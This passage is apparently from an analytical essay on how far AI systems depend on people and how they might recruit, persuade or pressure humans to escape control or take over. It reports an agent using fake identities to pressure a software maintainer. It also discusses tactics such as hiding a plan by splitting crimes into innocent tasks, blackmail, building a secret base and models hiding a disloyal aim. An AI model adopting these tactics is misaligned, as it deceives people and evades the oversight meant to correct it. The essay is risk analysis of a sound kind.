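- In Mexico, a man released a captive lobster into the sea for an agent. According to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, human operators supervised the agent and described pictures and videos to it. The man said he never received his pay.
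- At a convention, an agent noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This case, which Semafor reported, comes closest to an agent hiring by itself, but people had presumably given it the task and the budget.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to get work from AI agents and made no money. He first offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agents contacted him. He then applied for tasks, and one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic as an advertisement for a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

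RentAHuman seems to have far more workers than jobs. Its 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications. An AI with money could probably find someone to photograph a building or collect a parcel, because thousands of people already apply for such jobs without knowing much about the employer.

Some requesters also want help with fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote simple rules to detect abusive listings, and the rules flagged 52 of the 303, with one false alarm. The tasks included opening accounts under false pretences and impersonating someone. The typical price across all listings was $25 per worker. These listings are only offers, so we can't tell from them how many workers accepted.

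Clubic reports that under RentAHuman's terms, the person or company behind an AI agent is responsible for its actions and must pay the workers. An AI that had escaped its developer would have no such client, so it would have to invent one or recruit a real one.

### People who came for nothing

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. In 2025 its organisers told the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents sent invitations, found a volunteer to run the event and chose a park in San Francisco, and 23 people came.

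The agents fell well short of 100 guests, but they brought strangers to a particular place at a particular time without paying them. Many of the guests presumably came because AI agents had organised the event. Truth Terminal, the account whose jokes attracted a $50,000 gift, also benefited from curiosity about AI. Such curiosity would be of little use for a secret plan, since it depends on publicity, and it may fade as such events become common.

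### Can AI out-argue experts?

An AI could also get help by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, first appeared June 2026) tested AI against unusually persuasive people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

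The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, professional canvassers (who raise money by talking to the public) by 6.9, and the AI models by about 12.9. No individual debater or other human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

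AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in debaters who practised against the AI. But when the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write short messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

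In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, who came from a firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for that charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. A Claude model increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers questioned many of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

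The experimental conditions also favored the AI. All conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the participants were paid to take part. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message and may trust a friend's opinion more than a stranger's. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that speech or a face-to-face meeting might change the result.

### From a donation to a crime

Helping an AI to steal or to build a weapon could lead to prison, and most people would think it wrong, whereas giving 21 pence to a children's charity is legal and most people approve of it. Donating also takes only seconds, while a criminal accomplice might have to help for weeks, with time to talk to a friend or lose their nerve. If persuasion wears off, the AI would have to keep renewing it. It could do so with little effort, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations of this kind have a lasting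 effect.

The averages don't describe unusual people, though, and an AI in contact with millions would need only a few of them. Recruiters have found such people remotely. In 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in London that stored goods for Ukraine. Their organiser had taken instructions over Telegram from Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. An AI with money could make the same sort of offer, and the recruits might never learn who it came from. However, the police caught the organiser and the men he had hired, and they went to prison.

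An AI could avoid asking anyone to commit a crime by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. One person might rent a storage unit and another might receive a delivery, each for a plausible reason. The AI would then need to deceive its helpers rather than persuade them to break the law. This approach works less well for skilled tasks, because a chemist who knows enough to do the work may also recognise what it is for.

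### Pressure

To threaten someone, an AI needs leverage, which it could get through ordinary access to information. For example, an agent that reads a company's email for its job may come across an affair or a tax fraud. An AI can also pressure someone by making them believe that many other people disapprove of them.

In a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw an agent use fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, a person who looks after a freely available program and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused.

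We can't tell from a single refusal how often the tactic would work. People have used it successfully on the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many versions of Linux. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and urged him to share control. He gradually gave more of it to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan. In 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it within weeks because logins on his machine took about half a second too long.

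Pressure on the maintainer worked because he didn't know anyone was manipulating him. Someone who faces an open threat has a strong reason to get rid of whoever is making it. They may do the job badly on purpose or look for a safe way to confess, and if the AI is threatening to reveal a secret, the threat stops working once the secret comes out some other way. Threats seem better suited to getting one password than to getting years of skilled work.

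### Loyal users

Some people might help an AI because they are fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested. Some had come to regard the older model as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. Users again campaigned to keep it, with petitions and the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

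GPT-4o's warm, flattering style won it a following, though there is no good evidence that it tried to win one. Its followers' first campaign changed OpenAI's decision about which model to run. An AI that deliberately cultivated its users might do better. OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that would be 800,000 people if it had 800 million users.

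Nearly all of them were asking a company to keep selling a product, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than stealing a model's weights. A more worrying helper would be someone like an engineer who has access to the servers and believes that deleting the model is wrong. Sotala lists this kind of moral conviction among the reasons for releasing an AI. People may also be loyal to only one version of a model. Many of GPT-4o's admirers disliked GPT-5, so neither OpenAI nor the next model could count on their support.

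### Distrust

Learning that a message comes from an AI may not put people off. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Distrust probably matters more when the AI makes a promise. A worker can't sue an anonymous AI that cheats them, and several people on RentAHuman complain of unpaid work even though most customers there are human.

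The AI also has reason to distrust its helpers, because it can't watch them work. It could ask for proof, as customers on RentAHuman do. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of tasks required a photograph and 31% required some proof of the worker's identity. But if the job is illegal, a photograph of the finished work is evidence for the police, and few criminals will send a stranger their identity documents.

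Each attempt to recruit someone also carries a risk of exposure. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help with a crime, and one in a hundred of the others would report the request. The AI would have to ask about a thousand people to find one accomplice, and about ten of them would report it. It could reduce the number of reports by choosing its targets well or starting with small, harmless favours. If the AI is a chatbot that its developer still runs, the developer could also find the requests in its logs.

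### How long would the secret last?

Once people have agreed to help, any of them can give the plan away. Suppose that n helpers know about it and that each has a probability p of revealing it within a year, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them keep quiet for the year is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Helpers who know | Secret lasts a year if p = 1% | Secret lasts a year if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
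| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

The values of p are invented, and real helpers would influence one another. A loyal group might keep its members quiet, while one arrest could lead several people to confess. Somebody also has to believe the person who talks. Police might not investigate the first report that an AI is paying people to rent storage units.

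The AI's best defence against leaks is to tell most of its helpers nothing about its plan. Few workers on the Manhattan Project knew what they were building, but spies among the scientists who did know passed the design to the Soviet Union. People who don't know the purpose of their work also can't solve unexpected problems, so an ambitious plan would probably need some helpers who know it.

Secrecy gets harder over time, just as it does with more helpers. If each of 50 informed helpers has a 1% chance of revealing the secret each year, the chance that they all keep it is 61% for one year and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, for ten. An AI that still needed human accomplices after a decade would therefore probably have to operate in the open.

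## How long would an AI depend on people?

Accomplices would be only a small part of the workforce an AI depends on. It also needs people who have never heard from it, such as the operators of the power grid that supplies its data centre. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She gave that figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee.

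### What keeps an AI running

The times below are rough estimates for a large data centre.

| What the AI needs | Who provides it | How soon the machines stop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station and grid workers, fuel suppliers | At once, or after a few days if there are backup generators |
| Cooling | Technicians who look after pumps, fans and chillers | Minutes to hours |
| Repairs | Data centre staff | Weeks to months, as faults build up |
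| Spare parts | Makers of fans, cables, power supplies and memory | Months to years |
| New chips | Chip factories | Years |
| Supplies for chip factories | Mines, chemical companies, makers of factory machines | Years, once stocks of finished chips run down |

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trains a model on 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes. Software already handles many of these failures by restarting a server or dropping it from the job, but a person eventually has to open the dropped server and replace a part. Some faults are also hard to find. In a smaller job, numerical errors on seven machines caused 37 interruptions, and engineers took from several hours to several days to trace each cause.

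### A reason to keep people alive

An AI that needs electricity to pursue its aims has a reason not to kill the people who supply it, even if it cares nothing for them. But not every dangerous AI has this reason. A system that malfunctions may not take its own survival into account, and one that carries out a terrorist's instructions may not need to keep running afterward.

An AI that needed people could still restrict their freedom. It would have a motive to do so, because people who run a power station can also switch it off. Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical jobs. So an AI's dependence on people would protect their lives more than their say over the future.

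### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at RAND, studied whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they then tried to prove this wrong with three threats:

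- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had shut themselves off.
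- **Heating the planet on purpose.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. Some industrial gases trap far more heat, though, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable.

The researchers concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction without all four of the things they identified. It would need the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to hide what it was doing and get people to help it, and the ability to keep working with no people to maintain it.

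The last two conditions are in tension, because the AI needs people's help at first and must then outlast them. The tension is clearest for disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report warns that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI would still have to find the survivors at that point.

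The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. They called the heating scenario a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, although they weren't sure what AI would add to that threat.

Critics replied that the study had tested the wrong thing, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could spend decades ordering people to keep the power stations running while they built the robots that would replace them. RAND's fourth condition would then have to hold only at the end, when the AI no longer needed anyone.

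I think the critics are right that control is the nearer danger, but their example also shows what control requires.

 

Germany still depended on Dutch workers while its army occupied the Netherlands. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, Germany had to bring in its own staff to run military trains. It also blocked food shipments in retaliation, which contributed to a famine that winter. An AI with no soldiers or robots of its own could not have replaced the strikers, though it might have found ways to punish them.

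### Could an AI rebuild from scrap?

Byrnes, who expects a superintelligence that needs little hardware, thinks an AI could manage without industry much sooner. In a discussion under his essay, he imagined that everyone dies at once. One AI with von Neumann's abilities survives, running on a single chip wired to a solar panel, and it controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from parts they find.

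Byrnes expects this stock to last, because solar panels can work for 30 years and chips for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He points out that students have built clumsy robots for $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control. The AI would eventually have to make chips, but it could use a simpler method than today's factories do. It could draw the circuits with a beam of electrons, which is too slow to be profitable, and compensate by filling warehouses with the machines.

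A commenter objected that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The commenter expected the power grid to fail within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes answered that his panels weren't connected to the grid. The commenter then agreed that, on this assumption, an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The commenter had earlier guessed that an AI that hadn't first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

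Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how much hardware one mind needs. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 60 watts on average, once nights and winters are counted. A gaming graphics card that draws 350 watts would need about six panels and some batteries. But a model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes needs two data-centre machines, which together draw around 20 kilowatts:

20,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 panels

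The 333 panels are about as many as 17 houses would have at 20 each, not counting any needed for cooling. Two clumsy robots could wire up six panels far sooner than 333.

The robots' skill and the absence of people matter just as much. Repairing another robot's wrist is much harder than cooking a meal. Nobody is left to smash the panels in Byrnes's thought experiment, but RAND's researchers expect survivors in most disasters.

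These are mostly disagreements about what will happen and what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found the same pattern in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, where guests with opposite views on existential risk rarely disagreed about current facts. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. For example, engineers could give remote-controlled robots a pile of used parts and see whether the robots can keep one computer running for a year without anyone touching it.

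### How fast would the chips wear out?

Data from Meta give a rough idea of how long a stock of chips would last. The company trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which relays these figures, puts 30.1% of the interruptions down to failures of the chips or the links between them, and 17.2% to the chips' memory. Suppose that each of these faults destroyed one chip:

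419 × (0.301 + 0.172) ≈ 198 chips in 54 days

198 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 1,340 chips a year

1,340 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 8.2% a year

If a share r of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. At 8.2% a year, half would be gone after about eight years.

Newer figures are better. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job running on about 32,000 chips. The chips or their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight chips in each server, that means about 3.3% of the chips would fail each year, and the fleet would take about 20 years to halve. The true failure rate may be somewhat higher, because some faults in the connecting hardware also involved the chips.

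| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 85% | 71% | 51% | 37% |
| 8.2% | 65% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The 20% rate is invented, to show what might happen to an old fleet with no spare parts.

Both measured rates count every fault as permanent, which is far from true. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 38,236 failures on 9,600 chips in three months, or about four per chip, and still spent 97% of the time on useful training. Most of those chips must have been usable again after failing. But Meta's chips were fairly new and were maintained by skilled technicians in clean air. Old chips in a neglected building would probably fail faster.

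Even so, if an AI started with a million chips and lost 8.2% a year, it would have almost 80,000 after 30 years, enough for nearly 5,000 copies of the 1,000-gigabyte model. But the chips would need power and cooling, which would fail first in any data centre that relied on the grid. The commenter's "weeks" is a reasonable guess for how long the grid would last, and Byrnes's "decades" for how long the chips would.

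### When could AI manage alone?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone she considers clearer than AGI. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AIs are. AIs able to run a power station might still fail the test because people had kept that job and there were no robots to take over.

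Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three stages of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines' work would slow it more than losing the people's, and "supremacy" when it would do better without people. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors stand still if nobody drives or directs them. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, and the industries that make and power AI hardware to follow later.

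Robots are the main reason Cotra's forecast differs from Lee's. Cotra says manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't yet very useful. She suspects the problem is mostly their software, which better AI would fix. Lee puts more weight on the hardware. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. A human body also works for decades and heals cuts, while a robot may need a new motor after a week.

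If Cotra is right, robots could become much more capable without anyone rebuilding them. RAND warns policymakers that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

Lee's view comes from years of reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

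Cotra asked him to suppose that production of good robots doubled every year. If factories made 10,000 in the first year, the total after ten years would be

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million

She thinks a reasonably large AI population would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year forecast is possible on these numbers if the doubling starts now. The robots would also have to last. Factories would make 5.12 million robots in the tenth year, but if each one broke for good after a week, only about 98,000 would be working at any time.

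The AIs would also need to know how to run the factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work by then, since they can't make chips fast enough to meet demand. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable but isn't sure that replacing the workers would make the factories much faster.

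### How few people would be enough?

The number of people an AI needs could fall sharply long before it reaches zero. Cotra describes a population of AIs with millions of robots and perhaps a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AIs' instructions. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote in 2025 about a possible "industrial explosion" of factories building more factories, also expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them.

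Lee agrees that an AI could direct a whole society in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. But he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, because robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest, and the jobs are scattered. A worker in Taiwan can't free a jammed machine in a Chilean mine, for example.

Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain from mines to data centres and track how many people it needs. The number affects how an AI could keep its workers. It could not easily threaten or pay off tens of millions of people in dozens of countries, but it might be able to do this with a thousand. But each of the thousand would be harder to replace, so a strike by a few could do more damage.

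## How does access change the ways control could be lost?

An AI that depended on thousands of workers could still end up giving them orders. Writers on AI risk describe four main ways people might lose control, each starting from a different amount of access. In the first, an AI with few connections invents a technology that nobody can resist. In the second, millions of copies of an AI build a base that is too dangerous to attack. In the third, a few leaders replace their soldiers and officials with obedient machines, and in the fourth, whole institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI. In these last two, people supply most of the access themselves.

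### A decisive invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of how control could be lost in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI improves its own design until it is far better than people at planning, hacking, persuasion and research. It then prepares in secret, behaves well while people could still stop it, and acts openly only when resistance would fail. In the summary on Cold Takes, the AI's abilities include developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies.

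Yudkowsky gave a more concrete example in 2022. In it, the AI emails designs to companies that make biological molecules to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix what they send. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds a better one, which builds microscopic machines. These spread through the air, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a minimum, because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better.

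The AI in this story has little access of its own. It needs an email account, some money and a helper who doesn't ask questions. But it relies heavily on companies that already have the machines, chemicals and trained staff, whereas Alice, the stone-age genius, had no such companies to order from.

Critics object that such stories treat engineering as mostly thinking. New technology also needs precise factories, particular raw materials, experimental data and workers who have learned by doing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI building a molecular factory like Yudkowsky's would have less earlier work to draw on, since nobody has built one. It would have to do the missing experiments in secret, and a weapon meant to kill everyone at once would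 have to work the first time.

The critics also doubt that more researchers would speed up science much. Scientists publish over a hundred times as many articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, with no clear increase in the rate of progress. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered the board game Go within about a day by playing against itself, but biologists can't use that method to find out how a new drug affects the liver.

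Some of these examples are better than others. Having to suit three branches of the US armed forces and several allied countries slowed the F-35, but an AI working alone wouldn't have that problem. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and testing took most of the rest of the year. An attacker could skip the safety tests but would still need to test whether the design works. The figure for articles is weak evidence about AIs that could think faster than people and share every result immediately.

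The access this route needs therefore depends on how many experiments the invention takes. If existing records contain nearly all the answers, a few orders by post might be enough. If the invention takes years of testing, the AI would need laboratories, money and helpers throughout, and would have to hide them all.

### A base that people can't attack

Karnofsky thinks AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were several hundred million of them and they worked together. Their weakness is that many of them would run in a few large data centres, which people could attack or switch off. They would therefore want an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Cold Takes describes how they might get one:

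1. Companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and use them in management, in robots and perhaps in military drones.
2. The AIs mostly do their jobs. A few cause trouble and get caught, but the world doesn't give up AI because of it.
3. Some AIs acquire a base. For instance, they give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies buy land and servers in their own names.
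4. The base earns money, expands and gathers weapons until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.
5. Once the base is strong enough to go on the offensive, AIs in other places join in.

The allies could be people whom the AIs had paid, deceived or threatened. Karnofsky also imagines that AIs might sincerely offer them better treatment after the takeover. If the AIs already operated drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government that wanted their help. Governments might not recognise the danger in time, because they would see only AIs that wanted independence and broke some laws. They would have to decide whether that justified an attack.

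In the final stage, people could switch off any AI they suspected. But they would lose its work just when they needed it, while the AIs at the base kept working. Karnofsky compares the timing to a revolution, in which people who have avoided hopeless fights join quickly once they see a chance of winning.

The researcher Carl Shulman describes the unused computers in a world that runs very few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, find a human ally and rent more computers, and outsiders might mistake the operation for an ordinary trading firm. Keeping AI out of the economy would then leave more hardware for the one that escaped. This scenario looks less likely now that AI companies want more chips than factories can make, since an escaped AI would have to outbid them.

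Critics give several reasons to doubt that an AI could gain power through human allies. Napoleon and Genghis Khan attracted followers partly through physical presence and a record of victories, and an AI would start with neither. It could use a human front man, but its followers' loyalty would then depend on him. Authorities can freeze its money, and if it controls territory, other countries can blockade it. Even Vladimir Putin, with a large country and its army, has had great difficulty imposing his will on a neighbour.

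Chatbots now talk to hundreds of millions of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues found them better than champion debaters at changing opinions in writing. This makes the same critics' doubt that an AI could learn to manage people less convincing than it once was. But temporarily changing someone's opinion about a policy takes far less influence than winning the loyalty that makes someone defend a base against their own government.

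How quickly a blockade worked would also depend on what it stopped. At the failure rates measured in Meta's data centres, a base that couldn't buy new chips would lose only 3% to 8% of its chips a year. Without outside electricity, it would stop within days unless it had its own power station. A base is safest once its AIs are self-sufficient, and until then it needs suppliers who don't know or don't care what they are supplying.

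### Leaders who no longer need followers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Their special forces refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a leader with enough capable AI systems could do without most of them.

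The most direct danger is that a head of state or the head of an AI project has AI systems built to obey him alone. Robots and drones could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI could carry out surveillance and propaganda. If the public went on strike, AI could do the strikers' work. Self-driving trains, for example, would have weakened the Dutch railway strike of 1944.

AI systems might also have a secret loyalty. For example, the chief executive of an AI company could order the company's AIs to make the next model loyal to him while it appeared to serve the public. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide an aim until they get a chance to act on it. Inspectors whose technology was years behind the company's might find it very difficult to detect such an aim.

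The remaining danger is that a few people get sole use of the best systems. They could have millions of AIs working on weapons, hacking and political strategy, with no human employee to raise the alarm. These people might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

People's access to AI also affects how control could be lost. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic gave access to a small set of customers and to partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The post supports this head start, but points out that a private company decided which institutions deserved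 it. It argues that such decisions are a nearer risk than a model that carries out a coup by itself.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI may not make a dictator secure. A government can imprison a disloyal general but has no equivalent punishment for software, and "machine loyalty" involves none of the feelings or fears that keep people obedient. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. These are good reasons to expect such a regime to be unstable, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody will attempt a coup, since plenty of leaders have overestimated their followers' loyalty. If the machines did turn on the dictator, power might pass to the AI rather than back to the public.

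One reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that developers should never produce a model that follows every instruction, even for internal use, so that no version would help with a coup. Another person called this plausible and suggested training less restricted versions only when a test required them, then deleting their weights. This approach would not stop an insider from deliberately training a disloyal model, or a hacker from altering the training.

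Another reader asked whether a human takeover might be the lesser evil, an argument that 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also lists. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is p and a human coup would rule it out, the expected losses are

without a coup: p × 100%

with a coup: 10%

The coup then looks better whenever p is above 10%. But the calculation assumes that a coup would prevent an AI takeover, when it may make one more likely. A leader who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because most of the people who could check its work would oppose him. If the AI is misaligned, he has put it in control of an army. Someone replying in the same discussion therefore expects successful coups mostly to replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. A coup in one country also might not end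 competition with other countries.

### Handing over decisions

A society could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century. A café sells coffee that people like because people have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work.

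If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, who then have less influence as customers. Strikes are less effective when a company can replace the strikers with software. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. People may also stop learning skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to do translation in five years might study something else, which leaves fewer translators by then.

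Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires a plot, or even a misaligned AI in the usual sense, since each system might do just what its owner asked.

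*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal views, describes a similar path to a more abrupt ending. It compares two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before trading, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades each day. Careful firms therefore lose business, and the most capable AI ends up running much of the economy. If that AI later turns out to have its own aims, it already has the access that Karnofsky's AIs must work to gain.

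The essay also explains why people might not reverse course. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a standard that everyone once accepted, but it would now look like letting 100 people a week die. Electricity was already hard to switch off by 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting the country's power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

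The trading example suits the argument unusually well, because a trader learns within seconds whether a decision made money. In many jobs nobody knows for years whether a decision was good, and a firm that follows bad advice blindly can go bankrupt before its careful rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars, where the cautious company did best, counts against the argument. A firm can also check a sample of decisions without approving each one.

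Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies notice what is happening to them and fight about it, so he expects political movements, backlash and large conflicts long before people lose their influence. Even mistaken expectations can have such effects. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI is about to take every job could likewise bring down a government while most people are still employed.

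Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They think it would be especially hard to resist because pressures in one area spread to others. The order of events therefore matters a lot. Voters who had lost their jobs but kept their votes could demand a large share of AI profits, and would have a strong motive to. They would be in a much worse position if they waited until the state no longer depended on them. Jedlička expects some paths to reverse and others to change suddenly. He makes a steady loss of control look unlikely, but he doesn't show that the people resisting it would win.

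Delegation is also reversible as long as people can replace the system or change its instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. A town that uses AI to schedule its buses has lost nothing important if the council can hire a different scheduler next year. US workers have received a steady share of income through a century of mechanisation, which suggests that the economy is still far from permanent disempowerment. But we can't infer from this how quickly their share could fall if machines could do nearly every job.

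### People would have AI too

Grace argues that it is fairer to compare AI with people who have the best AI tools, including tools with no aims of their own, than with people as they are today, as most takeover stories do. For example, if an AI can design a better lock pick, people can use a similar program to design a better lock.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in 2022. They expect AI to have its biggest advantage in tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as writing code. Extra intelligence helps less in long-term strategy, they argue, because the world is so unpredictable. A human chief executive who used AI for short-term tasks might do about as well as an AI chief executive, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would have no great advantage over people.

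This protects people only if the tools serve their interests. Karnofsky's scenario includes AIs that pretend to help people while cooperating with the base, and a misaligned security program would be worse than none. Tools with a narrow task and no memory between jobs are safer in this respect, but may be less capable than an agent that can work on a problem for weeks.

Speed is another difficulty. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a program could still beat the program alone. Now the person adds little or nothing. If other fields go the same way, a human commander who insists on approving each response to a cyberattack will slow the defence. People could let their AI respond by itself within limits, though that means giving it more access.

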